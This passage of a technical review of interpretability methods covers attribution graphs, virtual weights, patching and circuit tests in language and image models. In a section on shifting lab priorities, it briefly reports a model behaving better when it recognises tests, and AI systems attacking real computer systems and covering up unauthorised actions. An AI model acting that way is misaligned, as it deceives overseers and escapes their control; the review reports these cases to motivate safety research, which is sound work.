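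$M_{ts}$ is the share of *t*'s input that comes directly from *s*. Multiplying the matrix by itself gives the shares that arrive in two steps, a third factor gives three steps, and so on. The total over paths of every length is

$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

A node's influence is the sum of its entries in *B* for each possible output token, weighted by that token's probability. The algorithm ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones until they account for 80% of the total. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target's influence, and keeps the top edges until they account for 98% of the total score.

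Taking absolute values prevents strong positive and negative paths from cancelling, as they could in InceptionV1's expanded weights. Suppose source X is the only input to two features, one of which adds 4 to the output while the other subtracts 4. Source Y is the only input to a third feature, which adds 2. The signed contributions sum to 0 for X and 2 for Y, but their influence scores are 0.8 and 0.2, so pruning keeps both paths from X.

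A node's score doesn't determine how much removing it would change the output. In the same example, X has four times as much influence as Y, but removing X would leave the output unchanged. The score measures the share of effects in the graph that pass through a node, whether they support or oppose the answer.

With the default settings, pruning keeps about one node in ten and one edge in 500. The thresholds are arbitrary, as Ameisen's team acknowledges, and they affect how complete the explanation is. The table gives the results for another acronym prompt. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs, weighted by influence, that the graph explains. Inputs from error terms and pruned nodes count as unexplained.

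| Share of node influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning a graph from 236 nodes to 55 makes it much easier to read with moderate loss, but the loss grows quickly with further pruning. Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The simple diagrams in published case studies show hand-picked parts of these graphs, and Ameisen's team deliberately leaves out parts that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features that merely detect a maths problem.

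Calculating the full graph for a long prompt takes a lot of compute, so the team can instead start at the output and trace back only from the nodes with the most influence so far. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which studies planning in language models, similarly limits attribution to the 7,500 most influential features.

### Weights that hold for every prompt

An attribution graph explains one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues write that the ideal would be interpretable units with connections that are valid on all inputs, and that their graphs fall short of this. Transcoders do supply part of what is needed, because the route from one feature to another through the residual stream alone has a fixed weight:

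$$V_{st} = \Big( \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} f_s^{\text{dec},\,\ell} \Big) \cdot f_t^{\text{enc}}$$

Unlike the expanded weights in InceptionV1, these virtual weights don't skip any gates, but many of the largest ones still make no sense. Ameisen's team listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, and many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

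This is probably because there are far more features than dimensions in the stream. In a plane, for example, three features can be at most 120 degrees from each other. At that spacing, each reads its own direction with a weight of 1 and the other two with a weight of −0.5, even if the features are unrelated. Interference weights are connections that exist only because features have to share space. They do no harm if the two features never fire together, but a list of weights doesn't show whether they do.

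Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding interference weights was the main reason for studying attribution graphs. A graph for a single prompt leaves out every connection from an inactive feature. They trained two copies of a toy model that represents 100 features in 20 dimensions, starting each from a different random point. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights were unrelated between the two. In a more realistic version, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding small weights would not separate them.

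*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies a trained one-layer transformer that completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E", where "IN" is the last token of the input. The largest virtual weight from "IN" to the output raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. "E" was not the top-scoring token on the direct, attention or MLP path, but the model predicted it because all three paths gave it a fairly high score.

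### Correcting weights for co-activation

One way to reduce interference is to take into account how often two features are active together. Dunefsky's team had already averaged attributions over many texts. Ameisen and colleagues added a version that gives more weight to texts on which the target is strongly active, called target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\; V_{st}$$

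The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over a large sample of tokens. The fraction is the source's average activation, with each token counting in proportion to the target's activation. In the following invented example, one source has a virtual weight of 0.5 to target 1 and a weight of 5 to target 2:

| Token | Source | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 6 |
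| Third | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 2 |

For target 1, the average product is (8 + 4) / 4 = 3 and the target's average activation is 1, so TWERA is (3 / 1) × 0.5 = 1.5. Target 2 is never active when the source is, so its TWERA is zero despite its much larger weight. When Ameisen's team ranked the connections of the game-name feature this way, most of the unrelated features disappeared from the top of the list.

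If the weight to target 2 were −5 instead of 5, the source might be what keeps target 2 inactive on the first and third tokens, but TWERA would still be zero. The correction therefore tends to discard strong inhibition along with interference. A per-prompt graph has a similar gap because it omits features that other features have switched off.

TWERA also gives high scores to some connections with tiny virtual weights because the features often fire together. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) object that the results depend on the choice of texts. Their alternative keeps only weights that are much larger than a feature's other weights, then checks whether the tokens those weights point to activate the feature. This method doesn't need a large dataset, but it works only for features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context.

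Virtual weights can be easier to interpret when the analysis is restricted to one subject. Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked only at features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the virtual weights between these features made sense. For example, features for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 excite features for sums that end in 5.

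The mathematics explains why such intermediate features exist. When a feature takes its input directly from the two numbers, its preactivation is a sum of one term for each number, so

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

If the feature fires for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, both terms on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be positive too. In the simplest case, with a threshold of zero, the feature then also fires for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which adds up to 5. No feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" in a single step. The model first needs features for particular combinations, which later features can group by their sum.

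Removing interference may still not make a whole model readable. The one-layer transformer that Turner and colleagues studied has 2.9 million parameters but 331 million virtual weights between its tokens, positions, features and outputs. Removing the 70% with the smallest estimated effect on the output raised the model's loss by only about 0.01, compared with a final training loss of about 3.3, but left some 99 million weights. Nearly half of a random sample of weights improved predictions on average, so a better filter would probably not help much. The team expects finding better units to help more than refining measures like TWERA.

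### Open tools

In May 2025, Anthropic published circuit-tracer, a library for attribution graphs. The announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, credits two of the company's research fellows, Hanna and Piotrowski, with developing it. Hanna and colleagues report that it works with models of up to 14 billion parameters. Users can create graphs without writing code on the website Neuronpedia, which now also offers a version that traces attention.

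The library needs transcoders that are already trained. Draye and colleagues released CLT-Forge in 2026 to train them. In 17 hours on eight H100 chips, they used it to train a cross-layer transcoder with about a million features for Llama-3.2-1B, a model with roughly one billion parameters. CLT-Forge uses circuit-tracer to calculate graphs and change feature values.

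## Testing traced paths by intervention

The software that draws an attribution graph can also change a feature's value and run the model again. Researchers need this step because attribution divides up a response the model has already produced, while most claims about a circuit concern what would happen if part of it were different.

A source's attribution can differ from the effect of removing it, even across a single connection. Suppose a source with an activation of 3 connects with a weight of 2 to a ReLU unit with a bias of −4. The unit's preactivation is 3 × 2 − 4 = 2, and so is its output. The source's attribution is 3 × 2 = 6, but setting the source to zero lowers the output by only 2, to 0. Both numbers are correct, because the source adds 6 to the preactivation but 4 of that only offsets the bias.

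The effect of removing a source can also be larger than its attribution. If a source keeps a middle unit switched off by subtracting 5 from an input of 3, the path through that unit adds nothing to the attribution. Without the source, the unit would output 3 and change activations downstream.

Removing sources one at a time can make redundant sources look unimportant. The network $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. It still outputs 1 if we remove either input, and outputs 0 only if we remove both. A researcher who ablated them separately would conclude that neither matters. Language models contain this kind of redundancy. In the "Aunt Sally" experiments, other attention heads apparently compensated when the ones under study stopped attending to the name.

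Contributions describe how a network computed an output, but anyone who wants to change the output needs to know the effects of intervening. A traced path is most convincing when it also predicts those effects.

### Patching

Causal mediation analysis is a branch of statistics that measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. For example, a medical researcher might ask how much of a drug's effect on heart attacks comes from lowering blood pressure. That part is the indirect effect, and the rest is the direct effect. Separating them in patients requires strong assumptions, because nobody can give a patient the drug and hold their blood pressure at the value it would have had without it. A researcher can easily make the equivalent intervention in a neural network by running it on two inputs and copying an internal value from one run into the other.

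Researchers began applying the idea to language models around 2020, and the methods that grew out of it are called patching.

Activation patching copies one component's activation from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome". The researcher records an attention head's output on the first prompt, then runs the model on the second and replaces the same head's output with the recorded value. If the logit of "Paris" rises, the head carries information about the country. The measurement includes all later effects of the change, such as gates opening or closing and any shift in which words later heads attend to, so it captures the influence on attention that a graph with frozen attention omits. However, it gives one total per component and doesn't show which paths the effect took.

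Path patching restricts the change to chosen connections. For example, suppose a source with activation *s* feeds a target directly with a weight of 1. The source also feeds a middle unit that computes ReLU(2*s* − 3) and passes the result to the target with a weight of 1. The value of *s* is 3 on the original input and 1 on the other input.

| Where the source's new value goes | Direct input | Middle unit | Target | Effect |
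|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3 | 3 | 6 | |
| Both routes | 1 | 0 | 1 | −5 |
| Direct route only | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| Middle unit only | 3 | 0 | 3 | −3 |

The effects of the two routes add up to the total effect here because the target only sums its inputs. If the target had a bias of −4 and a ReLU, its output would fall from 2 to 0 in all three cases, and the separate effects would no longer add up to the total.

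Patching requires a new run for every component or path, which is slow in a model with many thousands of them. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one run on each input and a single backward pass. It multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient of the output *F*:

$$\Delta F \approx (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}$$

Here *a* is the activation in the original run and *a′* is the value to patch in. For the unit at the start of this section, with *a* = 3, the estimate is good for small changes and poor for large ones:

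| New activation | Actual change in output | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −2 | −4 |
| 0 | −2 | −6 |

The last estimate is the attribution of 6 with its sign reversed. The estimate misses the effect entirely in the opposite direction. If the source starts at 1, the unit is off and the gradient is zero, so the estimated effect of raising the source to 3 is also zero. The true effect is 2. Attribution patching is therefore useful for finding candidates, which the researcher can then test by actually patching them.

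### Does the replacement model respond like the original?

Attribution graphs need an additional test because they describe a local replacement model, which could compute the original model's activations in a different way. By contrast, researchers used the hand-built curve network to test an account of InceptionV1's own units, and researchers who cut circuits out of image classifiers cut the same units they had traced.

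Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how closely the local replacement model agrees with the original model when a researcher perturbs both. They compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but may diverge from it further away.

A transcoder feature can match a neuron's output through the wrong mechanism. Suppose a neuron in the original model computes ReLU($x_1 + x_2 - 1$), so it fires only when both inputs are present. If the two inputs almost always occur together in the training texts, a transcoder feature that reads only $x_1$ will imitate the neuron very well.

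| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Original neuron | Transcoder feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On a prompt that contains both inputs, the graph attributes the neuron's activation entirely to $x_1$. Removing $x_2$ from the original model would reveal this mistake, which can't be detected from the graph alone, because the neuron would switch off, whereas the graph predicts no change.

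Ameisen's team tested traced paths by pushing the original model's activations along a feature's direction and checking whether other features and the output changed as the graph implied. Across prompts, the results generally agreed qualitatively with the graphs, with some deviations. The replacement model predicted the effects of a perturbation well a few layers downstream but poorly many layers downstream.

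Small errors that compound across layers would produce this kind of decline. For illustration, if each layer preserved 90% of the correct change, the prediction would be 73% right after three layers but only 35% right after ten. The decline is a particular problem for cross-layer transcoders, because the long edges that shorten their graphs span the distances at which the replacement model is least reliable.

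Error nodes, which represent what the transcoders miss, are one source of the discrepancy. They have no incoming edges, so a path traced back to one stops there. The error also stays fixed when a researcher perturbs the local replacement model, although it would change in the original model. Suppose an MLP layer outputs 5*x* and the features reproduce only 3.5*x*. At *x* = 2, the output is 10, with 7 from the features and 3 from the error node. If we set *x* to 0, the original output falls to 0, but the local replacement model still outputs 3, so it underestimates the effect by 30%.

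The amount that passes through error nodes varies a great deal, even within one model. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traced features in FLUX.1 schnell, a transformer that generates pictures from written prompts. The model processes the prompt and the picture in separate streams, which exchange information through attention. When the target feature was in the text stream, other features accounted for 84% of its preactivation, excluding constant terms. When the target was in the image stream, other features accounted for only 46%, error nodes for 30% and the model's inputs for 12%, and the rest was lost in pruning. A path through the image stream may therefore be correct and still leave out more than half of the explanation.

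### Features that matter because they are silent

Attribution graphs omit inactive features, but sometimes the most important fact about a response is why a feature was inactive. Ameisen and colleagues discuss how Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to questions about people. Features for declining to answer are active by default, but if the model recognises the name, features for known entities suppress them. The model then answers, and the graph omits the features that would have stopped it.

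Suppose the feature for declining receives 5 by default and −8 from the known-entity features. Its preactivation is −3 and its activation is zero, so it has no edge to the output. The known-entity features may appear in the graph for some other reason, or pruning may remove them. Yet ablating them would raise the preactivation to 5, and the model might decline to answer.

A researcher can still trace such a feature by choosing it as the target. Mazur and colleagues point out that their method divides up the preactivation, which remains informative when it is negative. But it is hard to know which of millions of inactive features to choose. A second prompt can help. A question about an invented name should leave the feature for declining to answer active, and the researcher can then look for whatever suppressed it in the first prompt.

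Mazur's team tested a similar case in FLUX. In the graph of a feature for cats, they found a text feature that responds most strongly to the word "dog" and has many negative edges. They suspected that it suppresses cat features when the prompt is for a dog. To test this, they multiplied the activations of selected features by a factor while the model generated an image. A factor of 0 would be ordinary ablation, but the team used large negative factors, which reverse and greatly amplify a feature's contribution. They used 12 scenes with three random starting points each, and annotators compared the images without knowing what had changed.

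| Prompt | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat features × −60 | Cat disappeared in 88.9% of images |
| Dog | Suppressor × −60 | No cat in any of 36 images |
| Dog | Dog features × −60 | Dog disappeared in 29 of 36 images, cat appeared in 1 |
| Dog | Dog features × −20 and suppressor × −30 | Dog became a cat in 36.1% of images |

Reversing the suppressor has no visible effect while the dog features are intact, but combined with weaker suppression of the dog features, it often produces a cat. Ablating features one at a time would have missed this. The evidence is incomplete, as Mazur and colleagues acknowledge, because the last two rows also differ in how strongly the team suppressed the dog features. The proper comparison would have been to suppress the dog features at −20 and leave the suppressor alone.

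### Tests in image-processing transformers

*DifFRACT* is one of three studies from 2026 that brought circuit tracing from language models back to images. The three studies tested their circuits in different ways, and some of these tests can show considerably more than others.

The earliest, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* from February, traces Gemma-3-4b-it, a Google model that takes images as well as text. The model converts each picture into 256 tokens and processes them together with the words in 34 layers. For each layer, the researchers trained a transcoder with about 164,000 features, only 48 of which are active at a time. Experts grouped the features into circuits by hand because the researchers consider this more accurate than automated methods. The cases include arithmetic on numbers in a picture, the association between Mars and a space shuttle, and a hallucination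 about a hand with six fingers.

The study tests its circuits in two ways. In steering, the researchers set a feature to a target value *v* and add the difference to the residual stream along the feature's decoder vector *d*:

$$h \leftarrow h + (v - z)\,d$$

where *z* is the feature's original activation. In circuit patching, they transplant a group of feature activations from one circuit into another with a similar structure and see whether the behaviour moves with it.

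The paper concludes that its circuits are causal and controllable. But the researchers ran every intervention on the model with transcoders in place of its MLP layers, and judged the changes in its predictions qualitatively. Such tests can show that the features drive this replacement model, but not that Gemma itself works the same way.

In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (October 2026) measured the effects of their interventions numerically. They studied how an image model recognises a concept such as "angry", which has no appearance of its own, and suspected that the model relies on concrete stand-ins such as fire and a frowning face. They collected 269,610 icons for 1,355 abstract concepts and traced circuits in two vision transformers, CLIP's image encoder and DINOv2. For the main analysis they used three sets of 1,000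 icons: ones that don't contain the concept's name, ones that consist mainly of the written name, and ones that combine the name with other visual elements.

Ding's team keep only positive edges in their circuits. The target concept starts with a score of 1, and each node passes its score backwards to its sources in proportion to their contributions. If a node with a score of 0.6 receives contributions of 2 and 1, its sources get 0.4 and 0.2. The team call this score MassFlow. To test the circuits, they ranked the paths by total contribution, added random noise to the features on the strongest ones, and measured how much the probability of the correct concept fell.

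The damage grew steadily as they disrupted more of the flow. At one of the higher noise levels, disrupting features that carried half of the flow made the correct concept about seven times less probable. The same noise on randomly chosen features had an effect several orders of magnitude smaller.

Ding and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, removing features and then restoring some of them. The circuit plus 3–4% of the highly active features outside it nearly restored the original score for the concept. A random circuit of the same size did not, even with all the outside features restored. The traced features are therefore important but not quite enough on their own. They conclude that the paths matter functionally but may not be the only mechanism.

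The noise test shows that the model needs these features to recognise "angry", but not that it needs them because they represent fire. Support for the claim about meaning comes from three human annotators, who judged 300 links between a concrete feature and an abstract concept. Where a majority agreed, they found a specific relation in 74.6% of the links, compared with 22.9% when the team paired features with the wrong concepts. A more direct causal test would suppress only the fire features and check whether the model still recognises an angry face without fire.

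### Does the graph find better features than simpler methods?

Almost any sensible method of choosing features does better than choosing them at random. *DifFRACT*, which appeared in June, includes a more demanding comparison. FLUX tends to paint stop signs red even when the prompt asks for white ones. In the graph of a feature for red areas of the image, Mazur's team found text features that respond to "stop sign" and promote red, and features for the requested colour that suppress it. They multiplied the red feature and three of the "red" text features by −80, after which the model usually produced the requested colour.

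The intervention could have worked only because it changed four features instead of one. The team therefore always changed the red feature plus three others, and varied only how they chose the three. They used 30 random starting points for each of eight prompts, and an annotator labelled the images without knowing which method was used.

| How the three other features were chosen | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
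|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Most distinctive compared with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| Attribution graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

Using the graph produced the right colour 5.4 percentage points more often than using co-activation, but the difference is not statistically significant. A researcher could have done nearly as well without computing a graph, by listing the features that tend to fire alongside the red one.

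The graph's advantage is that its features destroyed the object less often, in 33 of 240 images against 52 for co-activation. The 33 include all 30 images of a blue strawberry, so the graph's features destroyed the object in only three images across the other seven prompts. This model apparently has trouble painting a strawberry that isn't red. The comparison calls for caution because only one person labelled the images, a vision-language model that labelled them again found a smaller gap, and the team had already seen its chosen features work on three of the eight prompts.

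The graph outperformed co-activation more clearly in two other image generators. Among the images that originally had the wrong colour, the graph's features corrected 81.9% in FLUX.1 dev and 65.7% in SD3.5-medium. Those chosen by co-activation corrected 62.7% and 41.4%, and destroyed more objects in both models. Only a vision-language model judged these images.

Graphs may be more useful for finding features that no activation-based ranking would suggest. For the prompt "a baseball bat on a table", Mazur and colleagues compared five features that fire on the words "baseball bat" with five related features that influence the first five in the graph. The related features fire on words such as "glove" and "batter" instead, so a ranking by activation on "baseball bat" would miss them. Suppressing the first group replaced or removed the object in 45.8% of images, for example by turning the bat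 into a ball. Suppressing the related features kept the object's shape but removed its identity in 87.5%, typically producing a plain wooden stick. When the team suppressed both groups, a recognisable object survived in 2.1%.

The graphs also correctly predicted when an intervention would work. FLUX generates an image by removing noise in four steps. The text stream accounted for 89.9% of the attribution in the graphs at the first step and 5.4% at the last. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, while suppressing them during the last two never removed it.

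These successes support only limited conclusions, for two reasons. First, a factor of −80 is far outside the model's normal operating range, so an effect at that strength shows that a feature can change the picture, but not how much it contributed to the original one. Second, the case studies were selected. The team looked at roughly 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs, and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis. They did not select for interventions that later succeeded, but the results still don't show how often an intervention based on a randomly chosen graph would succeed.

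A preliminary note in Anthropic's May 2026 *Circuits Updates* reports that, in language models, a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour.

### Two laboratories change their priorities

Two of the leading groups in the field have moved away from tracing whole mechanisms as their main goal. On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks and would instead work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI safe. Nanda had co-written the mathematical framework for transformer circuits and the paper that developed transcoders for tracing them.

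Nanda and colleagues cite rapid progress in AI, which had created new opportunities and challenges, and the field's own mixed record. They see real partial successes, but attribute them to useful though very incomplete understanding. Near-complete reverse engineering still seems "far out of reach" to them, though they don't rule out that it could work with more time and investment. They think the strongest argument is that the new approach seems to have more impact.

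Their account of sparse autoencoders, which they studied for much of 2024, is directly relevant to error nodes. They had measured progress by how accurately a sparse set of features reproduced a model's activations. Accuracy improved, but nobody could say what a lower, non-zero error meant or how low it had to be. They learned more from testing specific predictions. For example, they expected a classifier built on a few interpretable features to handle unfamiliar data better, but it mostly did not. Attempts to make models forget selected knowledge gave similarly poor results.

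The team now recommends proxy tasks, its term for objective tasks on which success would be real evidence of progress towards the final goal. In its main example, from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests, partly because it had become better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with test awareness from the model's activations, and misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) stressed that this simple form of steering had been more effective than complex methods.

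One reader disagreed with the new direction, replying that the most important scientific breakthroughs often come from open-ended curiosity and that requiring visible impact within ten years would have excluded many of them.

Anthropic, which had developed attribution graphs, described a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December), Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly focused on a long-term programme aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models" by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, it had shifted substantially towards work that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had also begun to study how models think at other levels of abstraction.

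Lindsey argues that safety researchers now need interpretability to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and use, and anticipate how training will affect future models. Reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may also become a less reliable way to monitor it. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes the need for methods that inspect internal activations more urgent.

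The other pressure is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey writes that investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of the context drove its decision.

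## Neurons or learned features as the nodes

Most of the language-model graphs described so far connect features that researchers had to train, because they could label few of the models' own neurons. Training these features takes compute, and whatever they fail to reproduce goes into error nodes, where the tracing stops. If researchers could interpret the neurons, they could trace paths through the model itself, as they did in InceptionV1. In 2026, several groups argued that the neurons are interpretable enough to do this.

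The dispute concerns two easily confused properties, how few neurons account for a response (sparsity) and whether anyone can say what those neurons represent (meaning). A path through three neurons is sparse, but it doesn't explain the response if nobody can label them. If a response depends on 100,000 neurons, nobody could read the whole graph, even with every neuron clearly labelled.

### Why researchers gave up on neurons

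Unit 55 of mixed4e, which responds to both cats and cars, became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. In its feature visualizations, Olah and colleagues saw a cat's eyes, whiskers and furry legs, and the shiny fronts of cars, but no subtle feature that these have in common.

Another case, the car detector in mixed4c, suggested why polysemantic neurons exist. In the next layer, the car feature seemed to spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Since the network already had a pure car neuron and then mixed the feature with others, Olah's team concluded that polysemantic neurons are in some sense deliberate. Superposition would let the network store a car feature without dedicating a neuron to it, and a later layer could recover the feature as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

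To see how the recovery could work, suppose four neurons each detect one breed of dog, and all four also respond weakly to a car. A later unit sums their activations and has a bias of −6.

| Photograph | The four dog neurons | Sum | Later unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dog | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 0 |
| A car | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Two dogs of different breeds | 4, 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 2 |

The later unit detects cars, although all of its inputs are labeled "dog". It also wrongly activates when two breeds appear together, because cars and dogs share neurons. Someone who traced this unit back one neuron at a time would conclude that it responds to dogs. To find that it detects cars, they would have to treat the combination of all four neurons as a node.

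A layer with *n* neurons can have only *n* such combinations, or directions, at right angles to each other, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small ReLU networks represent more features than they have dimensions when each feature is rarely active.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways this can happen. In one, the features are at right angles to each other but not aligned with the neurons. For example, if cats produce the activations (1, 1) in two neurons and cars produce (1, −1), the first neuron responds to both, even though there are no more features than neurons. Rotating the axes would separate the two features. Under superposition no rotation is enough, and researchers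 need to find more features than there are neurons.

### Curve detectors that no neuron represents

A sparse autoencoder produces such a list. It approximates a layer's activations *x* as a weighted sum of learned directions $d_i$,

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where training keeps most of the feature activations $f_i(x)$ at zero. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this method to the network's first five layers. The autoencoders had between two and eight times as many features as the neurons they described, and each trained on 5 billion activations. Most positions in a photograph show background and excite the network only weakly, so Gorton sampled strongly activated positions more often.

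Gorton then repeated the experiment with drawn curves that Cammarata and colleagues had used on the curve detectors of mixed3b. Some features matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to orientations between those of the known neurons, where no single neuron had responded. The best-studied family in the network therefore seemed incomplete when researchers looked at it one neuron at a time.

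The autoencoders also split some neurons that had been hard to label. Unit 359 of mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. It separated mainly into a detector for each orientation, plus a third feature that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was an autoencoder error and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity. The double-curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features grew stronger. This supports the suspicion, but it also means that the features found depend partly on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton presents these cases as examples and doesn't measure how common they are.

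In mixed3b, Gorton first trained an autoencoder on only the 5x5 branch, which contains the curve neurons, expecting each feature to stay within one branch. In a later autoencoder for the whole layer, even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its weight in the 5x5 branch. Curve features were among the most concentrated, and many others seemed to spread across branches. A path that stays inside one branch can therefore miss part of the signal.

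*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) continued into layers mixed4a to mixed4e, where polysemantic neurons had made circuits hard to trace. It used autoencoders that keep only the 32 strongest features at each position. The features most associated with the 5x5 branches were for complex shapes in mixed4a, animals in particular poses in mixed4b and mixed4c, and then particular species. In one circuit, features for animals facing left and right in mixed4b both lead to a feature for animal faces in mixed4c, which leads to features for fluffy white dogs and dogs' legs in mixed4d.

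The circuit is a plausible sequence, but the evidence for specialisation is weaker than it looks. Bozoukov considers the mixed4c feature specialised because about 40% of its norm (its length) lies in the 5x5 branch, which has only 64 of the layer's 512 channels. If that figure is a ratio of lengths, a feature spread evenly over all the channels would have $\sqrt{64/512}$, or about 35%, of its norm in that branch.

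### Tracing language models through their neurons

Researchers looking for better units than neurons in language models developed the transcoders used in current attribution graphs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers dismissed neurons because of an unfair comparison. Earlier studies compared learned features with the coordinates of an MLP layer's output. Each of these coordinates is a weighted sum of all the layer's neurons rather than a single neuron, and features have no more reason to align with these coordinates than with those of the residual stream.

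Arora's team measured the difference on subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", a model should prefer "have" to "has". The benchmark has four sentence patterns, and for each one the team selected circuits on 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others. They kept the highest-scoring nodes in Llama 3.1 8B, set every other node of the same kind to its average activation, and measured how far the model still preferred the correct verb form:

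$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *m* is the logit of the correct form minus the logit of the wrong one, measured for the circuit alone (*C*), the full model (*M*) and the model with all the nodes ablated (∅). If these scores are 4.6, 5 and 1, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.9. The team also removed the circuit and kept everything else, which should bring the same fraction close to zero.

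Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. With integrated gradients, they were still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. Replacing integrated gradients with a method called RelP removed this difference, and about 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. The model has roughly 459,000 MLP neurons, and a neuron that appears in a circuit at two positions in the text counts as two nodes.

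RelP uses much the same arithmetic as the gated path sum in InceptionV1. It multiplies activation by gradient while holding attention patterns, normalisation factors and gates at the values they took on the prompt. One extra rule deals with the neurons of current models, which multiply two weighted sums *g* and *u*:

$$h = \sigma(g)\, g\, u$$

RelP freezes the factor $\sigma(g)$, a smooth gate between 0 and 1, but the product of *g* and *u* remains. Suppose the frozen factor is 1, *g* is 2 and *u* is 3, so the neuron's activation is 6. Value times gradient is 2 × 3 for *g* and 3 × 2 for *u*, which adds up to 12. Halving both contributions restores the total of 6. Without this correction, credit would double every time a path passed through a neuron.

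Neurons are part of the model itself, so a graph built from them has no reconstruction error and no error nodes. However, the experiment compared neurons with sparse autoencoders, not transcoders, so it doesn't show how neurons compare with the features in current attribution graphs. Setting the other neurons to their averages also preserves whatever the test sentences have in common, such as being English sentences that need a verb next. So the 200 neurons account for the choice between a singular and a plural verb, but the rest of the prediction may need many more.

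Sparse circuits can also be hard to read. Some automatic labels for the neurons behind one sentence pattern are clear, such as a plural suffix, but others are obscure. One of the four highest-scoring neurons at the subject noun has a label about chemical production processes for its positive activations and a label listing singular French verb forms, including "pourrait" and "va", for its negative activations.

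Edges between neurons are harder to prune than the neurons themselves. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. Edges worked best when they represented only the direct effect of one neuron on another, excluding effects through intermediate neurons.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The team also traced a two-step question, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The method selected 257 neurons, from which the researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful labels. These fell into six groups, for "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", saying a capital and saying "Austin". Anthropic researchers had found the same groups in a different model using a cross-layer transcoder.

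When Arora and colleagues multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4, every group except "state" could change the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, produced the capitals of other states. A single neuron in the group for saying a capital could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. These neurons clearly affect the answer, but people chose them because of their labels, and the other 234 remain unexplained. The team had also excluded 12 neurons that were active on every dataset at many positions.

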